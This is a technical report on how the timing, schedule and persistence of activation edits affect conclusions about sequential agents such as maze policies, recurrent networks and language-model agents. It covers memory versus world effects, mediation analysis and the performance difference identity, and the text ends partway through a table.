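# Timing and persistence of activation interventions in sequential decision-making agents

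## Agents that act over many steps, and edits to their activations

An activation edit is a deliberate change to the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and output. Researchers use these edits to find out what causes a network's behaviour, by changing one internal quantity, leaving everything else as it was, and observing what the network does differently. With an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, they have to decide where to edit and how strongly. An agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot controller or a language model with access to tools, acts many times in a row, and each action changes what it observes next, so researchers also have to decide when to edit. An edit can last for one step, recur at every step, or change a memory that later steps use. These are different experiments and can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

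In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent that moves through a maze containing a piece of cheese. The agent receives a colour image of the maze, 64 by 64 pixels in size, and its network computes a probability for each of five actions: moving in one of the four directions or doing nothing. The agent samples an action from these probabilities, the maze changes accordingly, and the agent receives a new image. One round of observing, computing and acting is a step, and one run from a start state to an end is a rollout.

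An agent's policy is the function that turns what the agent observes and remembers into action probabilities. Training shapes the policy using reward, a number the environment returns. In the maze, the reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the run. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with a discount for delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which mildly favors finishing sooner. Training is normally over by the time anyone edits activations, so the weights stay fixed and the reward is only a score that researchers may record.

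### What passes from one step to the next

Murphy gives the loop a general form. The agent holds an internal state z, its policy picks an action a on the basis of z, a new observation o arrives, and the agent updates its state:

z(t+1) = SU(z(t), a(t), o(t+1))

SU stands for "state update". Agents differ widely in what that update preserves. An agent's carried state is anything inside it that passes from one step to the next.

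A memoryless policy carries nothing over from one step to the next. The maze network passes each image through fifteen convolutional layers and outputs action probabilities, so the same image produces the same probabilities at step 3 and at step 300. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) point out a problem this creates, using a gridworld with two routes to the goal. At the square where the routes split, the network receives the same observation whether the run will go along the top or the bottom. Its activations are therefore identical in the two runs, and the difference between them is exactly zero. The activations differ only after the runs have split, when the choice has already been made.

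Memoryless policies also fail where one observation fits several situations. In Murphy's example, an image of a door may match many places in a building, each of which calls for a different move. A recurrent network handles this with a hidden state, a set of numbers that it computes at one step and uses as input at the next. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied such a network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. Their network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times per step. When the researchers fed it the opening image six extra times without letting it move, it solved 4.7% more levels. A memoryless network would have gained nothing from seeing the same image again, so the improvement must have come through the hidden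 state.

The third kind of agent is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses attention to draw on all the earlier tokens for each new one. Each token supplies a "key" for matching and a "value" to pass on, and the system stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) classes this cache as a transient memory that exists only while the model runs. A "step" can mean either a token or a turn, and a turn (one message or tool call from the model, plus whatever comes back) contains many tokens. The model itself keeps nothing between turns. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each turn is a separate request that repeats the whole earlier conversation, and the system reuses the cached keys and values for the part it has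 already processed.

Earlier steps therefore influence a language-model agent through both the text in the transcript and the values in the cache. An edit made at one token can affect both. If the system discards the cache and recomputes it from the text without the edit, only the edit's effect on the text remains. In the coding-agent workloads that *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) measured, a single request took between 3 and 127 rounds of model calls and accumulated between 9,000 and 374,000 tokens.

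### Activations, and three ways to edit them

Each layer of a network computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before. These intermediate numbers are called activations. In a convolutional network they are arranged in channels, each a grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the image. About halfway through the maze network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 values, or 32,768 activations, and a few of those channels have high values at the cheese's location.

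Suppose three activations stand at (0.2, 1.0, −0.5). An additive edit adds a fixed vector to them, here (0, 2, 1):

(0.2, 1.0, −0.5) → (0.2, 3.0, 0.5)

A clamp fixes an activation at a chosen value whatever it was before. Here it sets the second one to 5.5:

(0.2, 1.0, −0.5) → (0.2, 5.5, −0.5)

A replacement overwrites activations with those from another run, for instance one with the cheese elsewhere, in which they came to (0.9, −0.3, 0.1):

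(0.2, 1.0, −0.5) → (0.9, −0.3, 0.1)

The vector in an additive edit is usually a steering vector, a direction in activation space that shifts behaviour when a researcher adds or subtracts it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a popular method for computing one, which is to average the activations separately over examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour and take the difference. It also describes replacement, commonly called activation patching.

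Over many steps the three edits behave differently. An additive edit is added to whatever the network computes at each step, so if the second activation falls from 1.0 to −1.0 as the agent moves, the edited value falls from 3.0 to 1.0. A clamp keeps the value at 5.5 regardless of what the network computes as the agent moves. A replacement brings in everything that differed in the other run, including differences the researcher had no interest in. Taufeeque and colleagues used one mixed form, a one-sided clamp along a direction. With the threshold at 30, it raises an activation that measures 12 along that direction to 30 and leaves one that measures 34 unchanged.

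### Why reading is weaker evidence than editing

The older way to study activations is to read them with a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property (such as where the cheese is) from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, made this the standard objection to the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can even succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

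An edit avoids the objection because the researcher controls the comparison. The researcher runs the network twice on the same observation with the same weights and changes one activation in the second run, so any difference in the action probabilities must come from that change.

The Sokoban network shows that a probe can predict an agent's moves fairly well even when editing what the probe reads rarely changes the agent's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict which way the agent would next move from each square, and another to predict which way a box would next move. The agent probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 72.3 out of 100, and the box probe's was 86.4. They then edited the hidden state to change each probe's reading. The agent's behaviour changed to match in 49.3% of cases for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe.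 *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model, where many of the features that a probe weighted heavily had little to do with what drove the model's answer.

When an edit changes nothing, the network may still use the information, because a second copy elsewhere can produce the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes 456 runs of the open model GPT-OSS-20B in which replacing activations at a single layer with values from a run where the agent or its goal was somewhere else never changed the predicted action. This does not show that the model ignores the goal's location, since it picked a best move in both the original and the altered situation. When an edit does change behaviour, Barez and colleagues warn, it may have affected several features at once or worked through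 a pathway that the network does not normally use. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the activation influences behaviour, but showing what the activation represents takes further argument, and for an agent much of that argument concerns timing.

### One junction, two experiments

In an invented example, a memoryless agent comes to a T-junction with cheese at the end of the right arm. The network gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and "left" 0.1. A researcher clamps one activation for this step only, which raises the probability of "left" to 0.8, and the agent goes left. At the next step the edit is gone. The network receives an image of the agent one square into the left arm and gives turning back a probability of 0.9. The agent turns back and reaches the cheese two steps late.

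The about-turn does not show whether the edited activation represented the agent's goal. This network could not store a changed goal from one step to the next, so even a real change of goal would have lasted only one step. At the second step, the network computed exactly what it would have computed if the agent had wandered into the left arm by chance, and the agent would have turned back with probability 0.9 whatever the clamped activation represented. If the activation represents the target's location, the network recomputes that location from each image, and a one-step edit gives the agent a false target for one step. If the activation only pushes the agent left, the edit gives it a push for one step. Both accounts predict the same behaviour.

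Suppose the researcher now keeps the clamp on at every step, and the agent walks down the left arm and keeps walking. This looks much more like pursuing a goal, but a constant push to the left would produce the same walk as long as the arm is straight. A bend in the arm would distinguish the two explanations. An agent with a false target beyond the bend should turn the corner, while an agent with a constant push to the left should press against the wall.

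A single edit shows how the activation affects one choice, after which the normal network takes over. A constant edit shows where the agent ends up if the activation never returns to normal. Researchers applying the same clamp to the same network could therefore reach different conclusions. Someone who ran only the first experiment might report that the activation has a passing influence on turns, while someone who ran only the second might report a goal that can be redirected.

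The reversal would be more informative in an agent that carries state between steps, because the edit's effect could have persisted in memory but evidently did not determine what the agent did. Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar in Sokoban. They used an edit to hold their network to a poor plan, and when they stopped the edit, the network in most cases formed a better plan and followed it.

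### One state or a whole rollout

The junction also shows that "the effect of the edit" can mean either the change in action probabilities at a single state or the change in how a whole rollout turns out. When the agent first reaches the junction, the single edit and the constant edit are identical, so both raise the probability of going left from 0.1 to 0.8. If the left arm is four moves long, and the probability of each move along it is 0.8 with the edit active and 0.1 without, the chance of walking straight to its end is 0.1⁴ (0.0001) with no edit, 0.8 × 0.1³ (0.0008) with the single edit, and 0.8⁴ (about 0.41) with the constant edit.

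The first measurement is exact and needs only two passes through the network on one observation. The second usually takes many rollouts, because actions are drawn at random, and it includes everything the environment does in response. Mini and colleagues report probabilities at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the maze's top-right corner split. They also report the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to a given square, a measure partway between the two measurements. In the invented maze, that mean is 0.1 with no edit, 0.17 with the single edit and 0.8 with the constant one.

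There is a mathematical link between the two measurements, but it runs in one direction. Let V be the expected outcome of a rollout and B the width of the range in which outcomes can fall. For two policies π and μ, here the unedited and the edited agent, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that

|V(π) − V(μ)| ≤ B × min{1, sum over steps of the expected TV}

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions (0.7 at the junction), and the expectation is over the histories that π produces. To see why the bound holds, suppose the two agents run side by side, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. Their environments stay identical as long as their actions agree. If they have agreed so far, the chance that they disagree at the next step is the TV at that step, and adding up the chances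 of a first disagreement at each step gives an upper bound on the probability that the rollouts ever differ.

If a constant edit moves the probabilities by 0.02 per step, the changes add up to 1 after fifty steps, and the bound then allows the outcome to shift across its whole range. However, a large change in the probabilities does not guarantee a large change in the outcome. The single edit at the junction moved the probabilities by 0.7 but delayed the agent by only two steps.

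Measurements also show that an edit's immediate effect can differ from its effect on the whole rollout. In the two-route gridworld, Poupart and colleagues set the strength of a constant additive edit to shift action probabilities by a fixed average amount, about 0.1 in KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they match). The probability of taking the top route rose from 0.43 to 0.80. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes edits that make a robot arm move faster. At high strength, a constant edit kept the arm fast, but the arm failed at its task much more often in cluttered scenes.

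## When an edit is applied and what carries it forward

An agent with memory computes two things at each step. From the observation oₜ and the carried state mₜ, it computes an action and the memory it will hold at the next step:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = g(oₜ, mₜ)

The world then moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ under the action aₜ, and the next observation comes from sₜ₊₁. The functions π and g usually share most of their layers, so a single activation can feed both. In a memoryless policy, m is empty and only π remains.

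Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, use nearly the same equations, except that their agents update memory before using it to choose an action. They also add a random seed that determines every chance event in the agent and the world. With the seed fixed, a rollout is deterministic, so a researcher can rewind it, change one thing and run it again, and any difference must come from that change.

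### The schedules

A schedule specifies when an edit is applied. Let e be an edit that adds to, clamps or replaces the activations at a chosen place in the network.

- A single edit applies e at step k and at no other step.
- An edit over a window applies e at w consecutive steps, from k to k + w − 1.
- A constant edit applies e at every step of the rollout.
- A gated edit applies e at every step where a stated condition holds.
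- A state edit changes the carried state itself. It gives mₖ a new value before step k and leaves the network's own computation alone.

A window of one step gives a single edit, and a window as long as the rollout gives a constant edit. The edit is released when the window ends, at step k + w.

*VERS* (2026) uses a gated edit on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, where each step is a token. The method adds a vector to the activations of one layer, but only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning and, in the smallest model, only from the 256th generated token on. This condition depends on where the model puts paragraph breaks, not on what the paragraphs are about. Because the edit changes the text that the model writes, an edited run may contain more or fewer paragraph breaks than an unedited one. The edit therefore partly determines how often it is applied, and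 two runs under the same rule can receive quite different numbers of edits.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, edited the carried state of RWKV, a recurrent language model. They took the difference between the states produced by an instruction to use French and an instruction to write in English, and added half of it to the state at the last token of a prompt asking for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French without any further edits. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) does something similar in transformers by changing the cached keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt.

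Researchers can also repeat a state edit. *μVLA* (2026) describes two such experiments on a robot policy. One replaces the memory with random noise before every pass through the network. The other clamps the whole memory at its value from the first step, so the policy can read what it stored then but can't store anything new.

### Two routes to later behaviour

A single edit at step k can affect later behaviour only by changing the world or the agent's memory. If the network runs normally from step k + 1, the next action is π(oₖ₊₁, mₖ₊₁), where π is the same function as before the edit. The edit can therefore influence that action only through the observation or the memory. Because the edit acts only inside the network, it can change the observation only if it leads the agent to take a different action at step k, which then changes the world. It can change the memory only by altering what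 g computes.

By the same reasoning, a single edit has no later effect if the edited and unedited runs, given the same random draws, reach the same state sₖ₊₁ and memory mₖ₊₁. The next observation is then the same in both runs, so the next action and memory are too, and therefore the next state, and so on to the end of the rollout.

An edit to a memoryless policy can affect later steps only through its effect on the world, so an edit that leaves the action unchanged has no later effect, however much it changed the probabilities. In the invented T-junction of the previous section, a clamp raised the probability of going left from 0.1 to 0.8. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and sends the agent left if the number is below that probability. If both runs draw the same number, the clamp changes the action only when that number lies between 0.1 and 0.8, which happens in 70% of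 rollouts. The other 30% match the unedited runs from start to finish. Any difference in those rollouts probably comes from how random numbers were drawn, since even one extra draw in the edited run shifts every later draw.

An edit's effect can persist for a long time through the environment. Déletang and colleagues built a T-maze in which a patch of sand or grass at the start indicates which end holds the reward. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, so it loses sight of the patch well before the junction. They tested one agent with recurrent memory and one with none, and both chose the correct end at least 97% of the time. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with recurrent memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, but for the memoryless agent the probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after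 the other. The memoryless agent had been walking along the wall that matched the cue, so its position held the information that its network could not. A single activation edit that moved this agent to the wrong wall could likewise determine which end it reached, long after the edit was over.

Whether an edit takes the route through memory depends on where in the network the researcher makes it. Many policies compute the action from the memory with a few final layers. An edit to those layers changes the action, but it comes after the point where the network writes its memory, so the memory does not carry it. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, give the equations for Mamba, another recurrent language model. In each layer,

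mₜ = A mₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C mₜ + D xₜ

where xₜ is the layer's input, yₜ is its output, and the coefficients can vary from token to token. An edit to xₜ enters the memory through B. An edit to yₜ leaves this layer's memory alone, but it reaches the layers above, and each of those has a memory of its own. In a deep network, then, memory carries most edits to some extent, and only an edit above the last point of writing is certain to escape it.

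The persistence of an effect does not show what carried it forward. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that edits over an opening window of generated tokens still affected how a model formatted its final answer, after the reasoning in between. The paper leaves open whether a lasting internal state carried the effect or the model was responding to its own altered text. This report treats that text as part of the world because the model's output returns to it as input.

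### Crossing memory with world

If a simulator's state can be copied, a researcher can separate the effect an edit carries forward through the world from the effect it carries forward through the agent's memory. The researcher runs the agent to step k and saves the full state of the simulator and the agent. The agent then takes step k twice from that state with the same random draw, once with the edit and once without, producing two worlds and two memories. The researcher removes the edit and starts four runs, one from each pairing of a world with a memory, using the same random draws in all four. The researcher repeats this from many starting points to estimate the probability of an outcome for each pairing.

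Suppose the outcome is reaching the left of two goals, and the probabilities come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Unedited memory | Edited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited world | 10% | 60% |
| Edited world | 25% | 90% |

The top left arm is the agent with no edit, and the bottom right arm is the agent after an ordinary single edit, which adds 80 points in total (from 10 to 90). The edited memory adds 50 points in the unedited world (from 10 to 60) and 65 in the edited world (from 25 to 90). The edited world adds 15 points with the unedited memory and 30 with the edited memory. In both comparisons, the second gain is 15 points larger because of an interaction that appears only when both changes are present.

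An interaction like this could arise if the edited memory holds a plan. If the plan is to go left, an agent that has already stepped left can continue, but one that has stepped right must turn back first, and what it sees in the meantime may overwrite the plan.

No calculation can determine which route the 15 points belong to, and published methods assign them differently. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the interaction a separate term, calculated from the same four quantities (90 − 60 − 25 + 10 = 15). *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) measures the effect through a mediator (a variable that passes on part of a cause's effect) with everything else already changed. With memory as the mediator, this method would assign 65 points to memory and 15 to the world.

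Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split effects in the opposite order. They ask how much of a changed action's effect passes through what agents later do and how much through the state of the environment. Their theorem sets the total effect equal to the effect through the agents minus a reverse effect, which is the change in outcome from undoing the change in the environment while keeping the agents' changed responses. Applied to memory and world, the same formula gives 50 − (60 − 90) = 80, with 50 points attributed to memory and 30 to the world. In their example, a simulated clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overruled the AI at step 10, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of that, 0.374 comes through the later decisions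 of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 through the patient's condition. They also found cases in which the two effects, both measured from the original run, do not add up to the total. When reporting a four-arm replay, it is best to include all four numbers.

Trained agents can show the same kind of dependence. In another of Déletang and colleagues' tests, a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key lies in the room. One agent picks up the key 99.8% of the time when the door is closed and 51.3% of the time when it is open. The researchers calculate that the door's state changes the chance of reward by 0.23 through its effect on whether the agent picks up the key. That figure averages over open and closed doors. The agent needs the key only when the door is closed, so the effect must be close to zero when the door is open and nearly a half when it is closed.

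The closest published design to the four-arm replay comes from robotics. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested policies on a task in which a robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. They constructed two histories that differ in the original tray but end in the same state, with both trays empty. They then queried the policy with each memory under the same random seed and scored each action against both histories. Their two "worlds" differ only in which tray counts as correct, so the design isolates memory's contribution to one decision and excludes the effect of the agent's route through the world.

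Two details of that study also apply to the replay. Zhang and colleagues checked that everything the policy receives apart from memory was identical, including recent actions, controller settings and clocks. Any such item that a researcher forgets to copy becomes a hidden third route. They also scored both whether the action changed and whether it was correct. Swapping the memory changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs of histories in this task, but the robot chose the right tray with both memories under every seed in only 20 pairs. A change in movement after a memory edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit gave the robot a different destination.

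The replay has a weakness that their design avoids. In two of its four arms, the agent's memory records one move but the simulator is in a state that followed a different move, a combination that may never have occurred in training. The mismatch is usually slight after one step, but it may be large if the researcher copies the simulator twenty steps after the edit. The agent's behaviour in those two arms may then reflect confusion as much as the effect of the edit.

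### Paths that cross again

The replay separates memory from world only at the moment of copying. One step later, the edited memory may produce a different action, which changes the world and therefore the next observation, which in turn changes the memory. The 50 or 65 points credited to memory therefore include all later effects of the difference in memory, including those that occur through the world.

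A researcher might want to measure a narrower effect, such as the one that stays in memory until the final choice and never passes through an intermediate action. But mₖ₊₁ feeds both the next action and the next memory, so isolating the memory path would require mₖ₊₁ to take its edited value when the network updates its memory and its unedited value when the network chooses its action. Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness. Ou, He and Nabi (2026), in *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, explain that such a variable generally makes a path's effect impossible to determine from observed data without further assumptions. They study people, for example the effect of sustained smoking on blood pressure through repeatedly measured body weight, and nobody can observe the same person with two values of one variable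 at once.

The obstacle largely disappears when the agent runs in a simulator. At each step, the researcher can call the network twice, taking the action from the call with the unedited memory and the next memory from the call with the edited one. This confines the edit to memory for as long as the experiment requires. A physical robot cannot repeat the same moment, so experiments on robots still need the statistical assumptions.

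Work on mediators that vary over time also provides a way to describe release. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares a treatment given at every step with a control condition. It defines the delayed effect at step t by applying the treatment until just before t, then switching to the control condition at t. Any remaining difference from the control condition must come from earlier steps. Applying an edit over a window and releasing it just before the measurement follows the same design. The paper then splits both the immediate and the delayed effect into a direct part and a part that passes through a mediator. In a study that sent phone notifications to medical interns to improve their mood, the delayed effects dominated and neither immediate effect was statistically significant. Measuring mood only in response to the latest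 notification would therefore have made the notifications appear to do little.

### Strength depends on the schedule

Researchers usually report the strength of an edit as one number, such as the length of the vector they add. When memory carries the edit, that number means little without the schedule. Take a memory that keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step and adds whatever comes in:

mₜ₊₁ = 0.9 mₜ + xₜ

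Suppose an agent's memory is a single number that starts at zero, keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, and receives no other input. If a researcher adds 1 once, that addition decays to 0.9ⁿ after n further steps. If the researcher adds 1 at every step, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Clamping the memory at 1 instead holds it at 1.

| Steps after the first edit | One addition of 1 | Addition of 1 at every step | Clamp at 1 |
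|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 6.86 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 8.91 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 9.95 | 1 |

All three edits have a strength of 1 and are indistinguishable at the first step. Suppose the agent changes course whenever this memory exceeds 5. Adding 1 at every step takes the memory past 5 on the seventh addition, while the single addition and the clamp never do. A single addition of 6 would also have triggered the change, so this result doesn't show that the behaviour requires a lasting signal. To compare duration fairly, the researcher could add 0.1 at every step, so that the memory approaches 1, or choose the sizes so that the memory is at the same level when the measurement begins.

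The 0.9 plays the role of the forget gate in an LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used kind of recurrent network. An LSTM's memory cell follows

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + new input

where the forget gate fₜ lies between 0 and 1. According to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), the standard design had no such gate and kept the cell's whole value at every step, so under continuous input the cell tended to grow linearly until it lost its capacity to memorise. A constant additive edit would do the same to a cell whose gate stays at 1. With the gate held at f and no further input, *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) gives the time for a memory to fall to about 37% of its value as −1/log f, or 9.5 steps when f is 0.9. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) considers a cell meant to span 784 steps, with a gate of about 0.9987. In that cell a single addition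 of 1 would still stand at 0.99 after ten steps, and an addition of 1 at every step would head for 784.

In practice, a gate's value changes over time. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) gives the full formula, in which the gate depends on the current input and on the previous hidden state, the part of the memory that the rest of the network reads. An edit can therefore change its own rate of decay, and a new observation can close the gate and erase the edit at once. *Slower is Better* (2021) notes that the simple decay law also omits information that passes through the hidden state. That omission matters in the Sokoban network, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) show in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. When they replaced the forget gate with its average value, the network's performance fell by only 2.7%, whereas doing the same to the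 hidden state left it unable to solve any level. Predicting an edit's lifetime from that network's forget gates alone would therefore miss the main way its memory works.

An edit that accumulates in memory also may not change behaviour in proportion. An LSTM applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1, to its cell state before the rest of the network uses it. A cell value of 1 becomes 0.76 and a value of 10 becomes 1.00, so a tenfold increase in the cell raises the output by about a third. Paulo and colleagues found a related limit when they both added a vector to the activations and edited the carried state. The combined effect on the model's answers was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that the edit to the activations had already altered the state, leaving less for the state edit to change.

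### Stored or recomputed

An activation can keep the same value for a hundred steps either because the network stores it in a carried state or because the network recomputes it from each observation. The maze network can only recompute it. As long as the cheese stays in view, the channels that encode its location look like a lasting memory, even though the network carries no activations from one step to the next.

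In the invented T-junction example, the agent recomputed its activations as soon as the next image arrived, which erased the single edit. An agent's return to its old course after an edit ends therefore does not show that it noticed a disturbance and corrected it.

Recomputation can also make an edit appear to last. For example, a memoryless agent might start midway between two goals and head for whichever is nearer. A single edit makes it step left. The left goal is now nearer, so the network computes "left goal" from the next image and every later one without further edits. The activation keeps its edited value and the agent reaches the left goal, even though the network has stored nothing. In a four-arm replay, the whole effect would appear with the edited world and none with the edited memory.

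Taufeeque and colleagues tested directly for storage in the Sokoban network. They set the previous value of selected hidden-state channels to zero and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation and the rest of its state. This removes only the stored information that the network cannot recompute. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 channels they had identified as holding the agent's plan, and by 10.5% for the other 37 channels. It fell by 41.3% for a random 37 of the plan channels, so the difference is not due only to the number of channels. The network evidently stores much of its plan and cannot rebuild it in time from the current observation.

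Whether a concept appears to persist also depends on which part of the model a researcher examines. Wang and Reid gave a Mamba model a sentence about the U.S. state where the Space Needle is located, and tracked the concept "Seattle", which the sentence never mentions. In the state that one layer carries from token to token, Seattle ranked first among all the words they could read out, from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the activations that pass between layers, it fell out of the top hundred while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first at the end. Someone examining only those activations might have concluded that the model had dropped the concept and later recomputed it.

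Erasing an agent's memory is the obvious way to test whether it stores information, but the memory begins to refill at the next observation. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent with a cleared memory is therefore not the same as an agent without one. *MemJev* (2026) makes the refilling explicit for a robot policy by clearing its recurrent state at every decision and rebuilding it from the last eight frames. The robot's decisions became less accurate when the evidence it needed was older than those frames. In *DRAM* (2026), a robot policy succeeded in 99.0% of rollouts when its memory ran uninterrupted, in 91.3% when the experimenters reset it every 256 frames, and in roughly 73 to 76% when they reset it every 8, 32 or 128 frames. The underlying policy without the added memory succeeded in 96.0%. The robot therefore did worse with a regularly reset memory than with no added memory, probably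 because the trained network relies on contents that are missing just after a reset. The drop in success reflects this disruption as well as the loss of stored information.

A better time to erase an agent's memory is when it has no new observations from which to rebuild it. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) does this with a robot that plays air hockey. The robot's input never includes the puck's speed, so the policy must infer it from successive observations. In the test, tracking of the puck cuts out for 400 milliseconds while the robot keeps playing. With its memory intact, the policy clearly outperforms one without memory. When the experimenters erase the memory just as tracking stops, performance drops sharply because the policy has no new sightings of the puck from which to recompute what it lost.

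## Why a constant edit is not the sum of single edits

A single edit is the easiest kind to interpret, because the agent behaves normally at every other step. But the effects of single edits, measured separately at each step, can add up to far less or far more than the effect of a constant edit, even for an agent with no memory.

### Three junctions

In a hypothetical maze, a memoryless agent passes three junctions in sequence. At each one it turns left with probability 0.1, and an edit raises this to 0.9. Whichever way it turns, it reaches the next junction.

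In one version of the maze, the cheese is behind a door that opens only if the agent has turned left all three times. The unedited agent succeeds with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and an agent edited at one junction succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. In another version, every left-hand passage contains a piece of cheese, and the agent needs only one piece. The unedited agent fails only if it turns right three times, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

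| | All three left turns needed | Any one left turn enough |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Single edit at any junction | 0.009 | 0.919 |
| Constant edit | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Gain from a single edit | 0.008 | 0.648 |
| Three single gains added up | 0.024 | 1.944 |
| Gain from the constant edit | 0.728 | 0.728 |

The constant edit raises the probability by 0.728 in both mazes. In the first maze, this is about thirty times the sum of the gains from single edits. In the second, the single-edit gains sum to 1.944, although a probability can't change by more than 1. Someone who tested only single edits would conclude that the edit has a negligible effect in the first maze and a powerful one in the second.

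In a more extreme case, where the unedited agent never turned left, no single edit in the first maze would gain anything, but the constant edit would still succeed 72.9% of the time. Single edits can also have an effect that the constant edit lacks. On a city grid, one left turn changes where a walker ends up, but turning left at four successive corners brings the walker back to the start.

### The performance difference identity

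A network with the same edit at every step still maps observations to action probabilities, so it is also a policy. We write π′ for this policy and π for the unedited one. An exact formula from reinforcement learning relates the outcomes of any two policies, and stating it requires four definitions.

- J(π) is the expected return under π, adding up the rewards rₜ over T steps. The reward can be any score the researcher chooses, such as 1 for reaching a certain square and 0 otherwise.
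- The value Vₜ(s) is the expected return from step t onwards if the agent is in state s and follows the unedited policy π.
- Qₜ(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent takes action a at step t and follows π afterwards.
- The advantage Aₜ(s, a) = Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) is how much better action a is than what the unedited agent does on average in that state.

Here s is the full state of the world, even if the agent observes only part of it. Averaging the advantage over the edited agent's choices gives

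Aₜ(s, π′) = sum over actions a of π′(a | s) × Aₜ(s, a)

This is the effect of a single edit on an agent that is in state s at step t, since the agent acts once with the edit and then continues without it. The performance difference identity is

J(π′) − J(π) = sum over t of E[Aₜ(sₜ, π′)], where the states sₜ come from rollouts of π′

To derive it, follow a rollout of the edited agent. The advantage of the action it takes at step t is the expected value of

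rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ)

When we add these up over the rollout, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The value after the final step is zero, which leaves the total reward minus V₀(s₀). The expected total reward is J(π′), and the expected value of V₀(s₀) is J(π), because both agents start from the same states.

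Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the identity while studying how far a learning algorithm can change a policy and still be sure of improving it. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, restated it with the cancelling proof above. Both papers use rollouts with no fixed end and discount later rewards, which multiplies the term for step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. A course note, *Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves the version with a fixed number of steps as an exercise. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the identity to training language models.

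Each term is also the difference in average outcome between two experiments, one that edits the agent for its first k steps and then releases it, and one that does the same for k + 1 steps. In the first maze, releasing the agent after zero, one, two or three junctions gives success rates of 0.001, 0.009, 0.081 and 0.729, so the added steps contribute 0.008, 0.072 and 0.648.

How much each step contributes depends on the order in which the researcher adds the edits, so this breakdown does not show that the third junction matters most. If the researcher starts by editing only the last junction and then adds earlier ones, the success rates are the same, but the first junction now contributes 0.648. The terms add up to the full effect in any order.

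### The same terms in different states

A single edit at step t acts on an agent that reached its current state without edits. Its average effect is therefore also E[Aₜ(sₜ, π′)], but with states from rollouts of π. The sum of the single-edit effects differs from the effect of the constant edit only in the states over which each term is averaged.

An edit can affect the outcome only before the turn that settles it, which is a right turn in the first maze and a left turn in the second.

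| Maze | Junction | Effect of an edit if the outcome is open | Chance it is open, unedited agent | Chance it is open, edited agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 1 | 0.008 | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
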